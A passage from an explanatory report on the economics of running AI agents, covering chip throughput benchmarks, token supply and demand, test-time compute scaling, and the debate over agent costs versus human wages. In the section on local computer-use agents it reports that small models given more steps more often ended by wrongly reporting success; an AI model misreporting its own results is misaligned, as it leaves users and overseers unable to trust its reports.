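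Kimi K2.6 is also well behind the frontier. It scored 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Measuring capacity with real coding sessions

A direct test avoids many of these assumptions. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (June 2026) presented a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents fixing problems in public software projects. The sessions lasted up to 200 turns, and requests ranged from about 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, averaging 27,000. After each tool call, the test pauses for as long as a real tool might take, typically about a second.

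The test fixes a standard of service and finds the largest number of agents that a system can serve without falling below it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight model in the first round, Artificial Analysis set three standards:

| Standard | Speed that three quarters of requests must reach | Time within which 95% of replies must start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
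| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the exact limit. Systems may reuse caches, use speculative decoding and run prefill and decode on separate chips, as commercial providers do. Artificial Analysis also checks the accuracy of the output, so a supplier cannot gain capacity by degrading the model.

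Nvidia published these results for its GB300 rack and for the H200, a chip from the earlier Hopper generation:

| | GB300 rack | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |

The gap per chip is wider than the gap per megawatt because a GB300 chip draws more power, about 940 watts against 540 by these figures.

Part of the gap comes from batching. With 72 linked chips, a provider can spread a model's experts across the whole rack, so each chip holds only a few experts and can serve a very large group of users each time it reads their weights. A smaller system has to fit more of the model on each chip, which leaves less room for users' caches.

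Some of the 24-fold gap may come from software tuning rather than hardware. Nvidia supplied the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis made its own for the H200 and for a competing chip from AMD. Artificial Analysis warned that those two systems may have more room for improvement. Settings make a large difference, and it had seen those for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily.

The speed targets also differ between the two publications. Nvidia lists 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second and gives its figures for 30, a target missing from Artificial Analysis' announcement. The figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt therefore needs to be quoted with its speed.

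The GB300 figure is a useful check on Epoch AI's calculation. Epoch AI's total for requests of 25,000 tokens is about 50 streams per chip, and the benchmark measured 57.5 agents per chip with requests averaging 27,000 tokens. The close match is partly luck, since the models and speeds differ and only the benchmark allowed systems to reuse caches. But two independent methods suggest that a current chip can serve some tens of coding agents, whereas the short-request calculation gave 170.

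### Speed per agent against number of agents

The news site Forkast gives the GB300's result at 20 tokens per second as 91,507 agents per megawatt. Multiplying each number of agents by its target speed gives almost the same total:

91,507 agents × 20 tokens per second ≈ 1.83 million tokens per second

61,400 agents × 30 tokens per second ≈ 1.84 million tokens per second

The products are only a rough guide to real output, because some requests run faster than the target and agents pause to wait for their tools. But they fit the pattern in the Kimi K2.6 table, where the rack's output stays constant beyond the crossover and users share it. Lowering the speed from 30 to 20 increases the number of agents by half, and together they do about the same amount of work.

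A count of agents therefore means little without their speed. An owner could report twice as many agents by running each at half the speed, but they would finish the same amount of work, so the number of AI workers would not change. The main result in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* is now a curve of each system's total throughput against the speed of each request. That total includes input tokens read from the system's cache, so it is much larger than a count of output tokens and not comparable with Epoch AI's figures.

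Faster agents mean fewer agents per chip, and this tradeoff gets worse at high speeds. To make each agent faster, the provider has to shrink the batch, and below the crossover each reading of the weights serves fewer users. At 57.5 agents per chip, a company with ten GB300 racks, or 720 chips, can run about 41,000 agents at 30 tokens per second. At 90 tokens per second, it could run about 14,000 if the number of agents fell in proportion to the increase in speed, but the real number would probably be lower. The higher speed is worth paying for when a person is waiting for the answer. For work that runs overnight, the company would do better with large batches and slow agents.

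Claims about new chips also depend on the point on this curve at which they are measured. In August 2026, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported early results for its next rack, Vera Rubin, showing up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. "Up to" refers to the most favourable point on the curve, and SemiAnalysis, whose test Nvidia had used, had not yet reviewed the results. In November, Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026) reported a gain of more than 10 times per watt for agents on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Both figures come from Nvidia, and a buyer who plans to run agents at moderate speed needs the result at that speed.

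No single chip is best for every kind of agent. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents can need arithmetic, bandwidth and memory space in very different proportions, depending on their task and the design of their model. An agent that reads long documents and writes short answers mostly needs arithmetic, while one that reasons at length over a large codebase needs bandwidth. The paper expects providers to use a mix of specialised hardware, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill.

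### Whether supply keeps up with demand

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure uses an index that rates chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). An estimate based on FLOP alone would therefore have understated the growth in agents by a factor of 1.8 over that year, and by a factor of more than three over two years if both trends continued.

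Demand may be growing faster still. In May, Epoch AI noted that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. It expected the supply of tokens from a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year.

At the time, capacity still exceeded demand. All providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. Epoch AI concluded that the Blackwell chips could have processed all of those tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least with short and medium contexts.

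To estimate how much demand agents might add, Epoch AI looked at heavy users. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day, and some engineers at Apple reportedly had a budget of $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and roughly 47% of developers used AI daily in mid-2025. If all of those daily users consumed as much as the staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is two thirds of what the Blackwell chips could supply with 25,000 tokens of input, but eight times what they could supply with 128,000. A shortage could therefore depend as much on the length of the agents' contexts as on the number of chips.

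The tenfold growth is weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears, because providers served those tokens on hardware whose capacity was growing much more slowly. Smaller models, fuller use of the chips or a larger share of cached input, which takes less compute, must have made up the difference. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know which models produced the tokens, and that more efficient models can raise or lower the demand for large ones.

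Based on this comparison, Epoch AI predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller models. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. But the average price American firms paid per token fell between March and September, partly because some firms switched to cheaper models.

Manufacturers cannot increase the supply of AI chips at will. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 but has slowed to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, as the bottleneck in making AI chips, and they use its expected shipments to estimate future chip numbers. Long contexts worsen the shortage because they require more of this memory for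 each agent. Manufacturers must also join the memory and processor in one package, which few factories can do.

Electric power is a separate limit. A data centre with a 100-megawatt supply might use 60 megawatts for its chips and the rest for cooling, networking and other equipment. By Nvidia's figures, it could run about 3.7 million agents on GB300s, or 156,000 on H200s. An owner short of power therefore has good reason to replace old chips even if they still work. If memory or packaging is the constraint, new chips are hard to get, and the owner will keep the H200s running as long as they earn more than their electricity costs.

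## Choosing how much computation to spend on each task

Once a company knows how many tokens its chips can produce, it has to decide how many to spend on each task. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Using more of it usually raises the success rate but reduces the number of tasks the same chips can handle at once.

### Ways to spend more on one task

Suppose a shop's software sometimes loses an order, and an agent has to find and fix the fault. The simplest way to use more compute is to let the agent reason for longer, so it can trace the program step by step and correct its own mistakes. The shop can also run ten agents separately, have each write a repair, and keep one that passes the tests. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls longer reasoning "sequential" scaling and separate attempts "parallel" scaling.

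Search combines the two. The agent lists several possible causes, scores them, drops the unlikely ones and investigates the rest further. Game-playing programs used search long before language models did. IBM's Deep Blue examined more than 100 million chess positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, needed to examine far fewer, because one neural network proposed promising moves and another scored the resulting positions.

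Several agents can also work together. In a debate, each agent reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. In a mixture of agents, a first layer of model copies writes answers, and the copies in each later layer read all the previous layer's answers and write improved versions. After the last layer, one copy merges the results into a single answer.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

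If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, a single attempt fails 95% of the time. The probability that all 45 attempts fail is 0.95^45, or about 10%, so the chance of at least one success is about 90%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
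|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 90 | 99% |

A company that runs all 45 attempts at once pays for all of them. If it runs them one after another and stops at the first success, it pays for 18 on average, but it may wait much longer for the answer.

The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is right. Of 45 answers, two or three will typically be right, but a company that cannot tell which ones gains nothing from the extra answers, because one picked at random is still right only 5% of the time. Programmers can often check answers by running tests, and mathematicians can use software that checks proofs, but checking a legal opinion may require another lawyer.

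Accepted answers can often be wrong even when the checker is fairly good. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts the 50 right answers and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 51% of the time, however many attempts are made.

The formula also requires the success rate for the particular task, and using an average over many tasks can give the wrong prediction. If half the tasks have a 10% success rate per attempt and the other half are impossible for the model, the average is 5%. After 45 attempts at each task, the model will have solved nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the total. The formula would predict 90% if it used the average.

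Without a checker, one option is to take a vote among the answers. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. METR (2026) cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which voting and automatic scoring stopped helping after several hundred attempts in fields without automatic checks. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) reports that, on its test of organising scattered information, combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra changed the score by half a point or less. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three added 4.5 points, so the runs did contain better answers. Setting the model to reason harder used 12% more tokens without raising the score.

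More attempts can make the result worse when the judge choosing among them is inaccurate. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model in which a judge chooses among k answers. The error keeps falling as k grows if the judge's scoring is close to the truth, but if the scoring is far off, the error starts rising past some optimal k, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge scores highly. They found a similar optimum when small language models solved school mathematics problems and another model judged the answers.

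### Several agents at an equal budget

Comparisons of multi-agent systems often give the group far more compute than the single agent. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compared methods at similar budgets, counting the time to move data from memory as well as the arithmetic. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. These were the best results with up to about 20 times the compute of a single chain of thought:

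| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 64.3% |
| Vote among separate answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 71.4% |

The mixture of agents scored 7.1 points higher than the single chain of thought, but simple voting accounted for 4.4 of those points. Having the agents read each other's work therefore added 2.7 points. When one model repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer, the results were worse than when it answered once.

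Extra compute helped least on easy questions. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the model got them right with a single chain of thought. With 15 to 20 times the compute, average accuracy across all the methods rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. A company could save most of the extra cost by using the extra compute only on the harder questions.

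The mixture of agents scores 7.1 points higher than a single chain of thought but uses 20 times the compute. A single chain of thought answers about 643 of 1,000 questions correctly. With the same compute, the mixture of agents can attempt only 50 questions and answers about 36 correctly. The test used a 2024 model and short questions, so it is weak evidence about today's agents on long tasks.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

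A developer can often get the same performance by training a model more or by letting it compute for longer on each task. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord cites early estimates by Jones (2021) and by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). They suggest that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more training. Ord offers a rule of thumb that falls within this range:

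effective tenfolds of training = tenfolds of training + 0.7 × tenfolds of inference

Increasing inference compute by a factor of 100 (two orders of magnitude) is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 25 (1.4 orders of magnitude). Replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (about 1.4 orders of magnitude).

Whether extra training or extra inference is cheaper depends on how many tasks the model will do, because the developer pays for training once and for inference on every task. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and costs $0.10 per task to run. Training a new model with ten times the computation would cost $1 billion. Using 25 times the inference on the existing model would instead raise the cost of each task by $2.40, to $2.50. If the new model costs $0.10 per task to run, the two options cost the same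 at about 420 million tasks. A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly, making the new model cheaper, but longer inference is far cheaper for a few thousand difficult research problems.

Newer data give a similar rate, though the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The models trained with less compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the other models reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller still, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer FLOP per token.

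The rate holds only over a limited range. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget. The rate also varies by task. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had nine times as much training as gpt-oss-20b, gained five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token. Ord expects longer inference to help most on tasks whose solutions are easy to verify and on tasks that take people a long time.

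### Why repeated attempts favour small models

A developer that knows how many attempts its users will make can plan training and inference together. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how to do this for a model with N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts at each question. The developer has to stay within two budgets:

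6 × N × D ≤ training budget

2 × N × k ≤ inference budget per token

The 6 and the 2 are the FLOP per parameter for training and inference. N appears in both lines, so a model half the size can train on twice as many tokens and make twice as many attempts for the same money. The widely used Chinchilla recipe is based only on the training budget and uses about 20 training tokens per parameter.

Roberts and colleagues predict the model's error, L, with a sum:

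L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + G ÷ k^γ

E is the error that remains however large the budgets are. The other three terms shrink as N, D and k grow, respectively, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to 106 small models. Making the model smaller increases the N term but reduces the other two. A second version predicts accuracy directly and allows for some questions being harder than others. Under both versions, the best model is much smaller, and trained for much longer, than under Chinchilla.

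They then tested the prediction with real models on the same budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best model trained by the Chinchilla recipe had 455 million parameters. Its training budget covered about 9 billion tokens, and its inference budget covered two attempts. A model with 37 million parameters could train on about 115 billion tokens and make 27 attempts. It found the right word 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the larger model. The smaller models trained on more tokens did better on all eight tasks.

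An invented example shows why this can happen. A large model solves 30% of problems in one attempt. A model a quarter of the size solves 15% in one attempt, but can make four attempts for the same cost. If every problem is equally hard, the smaller model solves 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, in four attempts.

That advantage depends on a perfect checker. Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, but a user who cannot recognise the right answer would do better with the large model's 30%. Wunderlich and colleagues tested methods that had to choose one answer without an answer key, and found that a larger model answering once could be more efficient than a smaller one using heavy test-time compute. The joint law is also based on models with fewer than a billion parameters and on simple tasks, so its exact recommendations may not carry over to frontier models.

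Developers already train small models for longer to save on inference. Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, about 890 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that Chinchilla recommends.

### How much frontier agents gain from larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how larger computation budgets affect agents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each agent could submit answers repeatedly, and software summarised the earlier text when it grew too long. In half the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was right.

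The table shows the average gain from using a much larger budget than usual. The last two columns compare one long run with ten short ones that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain (points) | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
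| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token budgets being compared started high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, so most of the benefit came within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

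On HealthBench, the measured benefit of extra computation depends heavily on which answer is scored. A single long run hardly improved beyond 16,000 tokens, and most runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. Fresh runs produced more varied answers, but McFadyen and colleagues scored only the best one, which a patient could not pick out without an answer key. When they scored the first or last answer instead, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers.

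A reliable signal of success helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. Ten short runs began to outperform a single long one at about 219,000 tokens on that benchmark, but only at 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro, where each run needs many steps before it makes progress. Newer models gained less from using several short runs, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long run.

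Larger budgets helped consistently in cybersecurity. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models on two simulated networks, reports no sign of this pattern levelling off within the budgets tested.

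Larger budgets also let agents complete longer tasks. AISI measured the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to 14. At $1.45 per million tokens, the price in the earlier caching example, the same increase raises the maximum cost of an attempt from about $3.60 to $72.50.

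AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A small fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

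### Where the returns flatten

RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by the METR researcher joelbkr, describes how early models' best score on these tasks kept rising as METR researchers added separate attempts. The researchers had expected scores to level off quickly, and the score from a single attempt did level off with time. RE-Bench tasks usually show the agent its score as it works, so keeping the best attempt is easy.

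In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured when a long run stops being worth extending. They gave four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. They scored each solution automatically and converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

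Separate attempts provide a simple baseline. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all equally good on average, the first side will have the best attempt 10 times in 11, which is a 400-point lead on the Elo scale. Making ten times as many separate attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the problem.

At first, the agents gained more from extra tokens in a single run than from separate runs, because they could build on earlier work. Later they gained less. On one packing problem, the crossover came at 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three runs. Three runs beat one long run by 264 points (equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short runs by 355 points (about 89%). Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then finds it hard to abandon. In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, by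 contrast, the best human contestants gained more from later doublings of their time than from earlier ones.

Small models can stop benefiting from extra steps much sooner. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) gave models that can run on a single chip 361 tasks, such as changing settings or editing files. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 barely improved the success rate for most of the models. Fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of steps, but more ended with it wrongly reporting success. A company therefore cannot assume that a cheap model will match an expensive one if it is allowed enough steps.

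### Dividing $1,000 between tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks when a company spends $1 on each, 60% at $10 and 80% at $100. The company has $1,000, and every task is worth the same. The table shows how many successes it can expect, depending on how many tasks it has.

| Tasks available | $1 each | $10 each | $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 60 | 8 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 8 |
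| 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

How much to spend on each task depends on how many tasks there are. Suppose a company has $1,000 and can make one attempt at each task, for either $1 or $100, and the $100 attempt is twice as likely to succeed. With 1,000 tasks, $1 attempts produce 50 times as many successes on average as $100 attempts, because the company can make 100 times as many of them. With only ten tasks, $1 attempts leave $990 unspent, and the company gets twice as many successes on average by spending $100 on each.

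If the company can keep unspent money, the choice depends on what a success is worth. METR describes this as choosing the spending that maximizes value minus cost. Going from $1 to $10 per task costs $9 more and raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, so each additional success costs $45. Going from $10 to $100 costs $90 more for another 20 points, or $450 per additional success. The company should therefore spend $1 on tasks worth less than $45, $10 on those worth between $45 and $450, and $100 on those worth more. Correcting a product description might belong in the first group, and finding a security flaw in a bank's software in the last.

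When tasks are hard, expensive attempts can produce more successes for the same budget, even if there are plenty of tasks to attempt. For example, if $1 attempts never succeed, $10 attempts succeed 2% of the time and $100 attempts succeed 50% of the time, a $1,000 budget would produce no successes with $1 attempts, an average of two with $10 attempts and an average of five with $100 attempts.

Retries can also change how much it makes sense to spend on each attempt. If the company can recognise a success for free, and each $1 attempt has a 40% chance of success on every task, four attempts succeed 87% of the time for at most $4, which beats a single $100 attempt. But a 40% average may instead mean that the agent always succeeds on 40% of the tasks at that price and always fails on the rest, in which case cheap retries add nothing.

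In that second case, the company can still save money by trying every task cheaply first and spending more only on the failures. With ten tasks, it spends $10 on the first round and completes four. It then spends $60 on the remaining six and completes two, and $400 on the last four and completes two more. It gets eight successes for $470 instead of $1,000, provided that the costlier attempts succeed on everything the cheaper ones do.

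Cheap attempts lose some of their advantage when failures take work to find and repair. PitchBook assumed that each failure costs $17. At that figure, each success costs $28 in total whether the company spends $1 or $10 on each task. If a failure costs more than $17, the $10 attempt is cheaper per success than the $1 attempt, and above $260 the $100 attempt is cheapest, however many tasks are waiting.

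## Comparing the cost of an AI worker with a person's wage

When people already do a kind of work, their wage limits what an agent's successful attempt is worth. A company has little reason to pay $500 for an agent to make a repair that an engineer would make for $240, unless it needs the repair sooner than an engineer could start. The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task divided by what an employer would pay a person to do it. At a ratio of 3%, inference for the $240 repair costs $7.20.

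Researchers disagree about whether the cost of an AI worker is rising relative to a person's wage. Running a frontier agent on a task costs far more than it did a few years ago, but agents also complete much longer tasks. If cost has grown faster than task length, each new generation is more expensive relative to people, and companies could afford only a few of the best AI workers at first. If the two have grown at the same rate, AI workers compare as favourably with people on cost as they did before, and the models' capabilities are the main limit on automation.

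### How METR measures task length

Both sides use METR's time horizons. Like AISI's, these measure task length in human working time, but usually at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timing, it may use an expert's estimate. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the success rate to the human time. The curve can be written as:

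success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't cover everything an employee does in two hours, because the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were also new to the material, and someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

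Time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

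A tenfold increase on this scale can reflect a larger or smaller gain in ability, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

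### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

Toby Ord asked METR what its tests had cost, but total spending turned out to be a poor guide. METR runs its agents until their results stop improving, and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to get there. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results that shows each model's horizon at different spending limits per task. The calculation is:

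hourly cost = spending limit per task ÷ time horizon at that limit

Ord marks two points on each model's curve. At the "sweet spot", the hourly cost is lowest. At the "saturation point", spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord also gives some hourly costs for particular task lengths:

| | Hourly cost at a shorter horizon | Hourly cost near the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | $13 |
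| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 | $350 |
| Software engineer | $120 | $120 |

GPT-5 needed a spending limit of about $240 per task to reach a two-hour horizon. An engineer would cost as much for two hours of work, but GPT-5 would still fail half the tasks of that length.

Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, part of the growth in horizons comes from spending that cannot continue, and practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend. But the chart covered only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend line. He was puzzled by the high figures for OpenAI's models, which METR seemed to have estimated from the price of the older o1.

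### The reply from METR's run data

A March 2026 post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reached the opposite conclusion using METR's records of individual runs. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks about as long as the model's horizon, estimated what their tokens cost, and divided that by the cost of having a person do the task. For the frontier models of the time, the typical ratio was about 3%, or $3.60 an hour at the engineer's wage Ord used. The ratio did not trend upward from one model to the next, and among successful runs it was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

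The post then tested whether horizons would have grown more slowly if companies had refused to spend much. It defined an affordable horizon, the longest task for which a model has at least a 50% chance of succeeding within a spending cap:

chance of affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

A four-hour task that would cost $480 in wages has a budget of $15 under a cap of 1/32 of the human cost. If the agent completes 60% of such tasks, and 90% of its successes cost less than $15, it has a 54% chance of completing one within the cap, so its affordable horizon is longer than four hours. Redwood Research found that this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of human cost, 1/32, or absent. If very high spending had driven the growth, the strict cap should have slowed it.

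The post also explains why Ord's figures are so much higher. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reaches that range only with a spending limit above $10. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so successes on much longer tasks raise the horizon, and the limit must be high enough to cover them. Ord's formula in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

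That mismatch would inflate the hourly cost only 2.5 times if cost rose in proportion to length. The rest of the overstatement comes from treating a limit as a typical cost. The limit has to be high enough to cover expensive runs, but most runs cost far less. By the post's calculation, Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Redwood Research applied Ord's method to its own price estimates and got $5 to $59 an hour, so every model was cheaper than a $120-an-hour engineer even without the correction.

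### Testing both sides

The objection to Ord's division is sound. A month earlier, in comments on Greenblatt (2026), *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord had accepted a related point, that METR's curves do not show the best a model can do for a given sum. METR produced the curves by cutting runs off at different costs. An agent that expects a large budget may leave important work until late, so it looks worse at a low limit than one that plans for that limit from the start. That exchange came before the Redwood Research post, so it doesn't address the GPT-5 figures.

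Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons AI costs rise. The first is that tasks get longer. A task that would take a person twice as long may need twice the tokens, which leaves the ratio of AI cost to human cost unchanged and can continue indefinitely. The second is spending a larger share of the human cost on the same task, which can continue only until AI costs as much as the person. Ord replied that newer models do not always improve on older ones at every budget. For example, o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three had few tokens. Even a model that is better at every budget can have a sweet spot that costs more per hour than its predecessor's.

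Ord's comparison also leaves out later price falls, since, as Epoch AI pointed out, each model was among the best available at its release.

The Redwood Research figures are also imperfect because they count only successful runs, and at any given task length a model may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. Including failed runs raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but made little difference for most other models. At the 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed and selection matters less, the ratios also stayed well below 1 and showed no upward trend. The evidence that the ratio was not rising is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 3% figure.

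METR's data gave the total tokens for each run but not how they divided between input and output, so the post used the simple average of the two prices on OpenRouter. The true cost can't be much higher than this estimate, because even a run consisting entirely of output would cost less than twice as much, but it could be far lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simple average is $17.50 per million tokens, while the earlier example with 90% cached input came to $1.45. The post compared its method with the few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found it reasonable.

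The human side of the ratio is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would put a 3% cost ratio anywhere from 1.3% to 7%. If an engineer who knows the project needs only a quarter of the time METR recorded, the 3% ratio becomes 12%.

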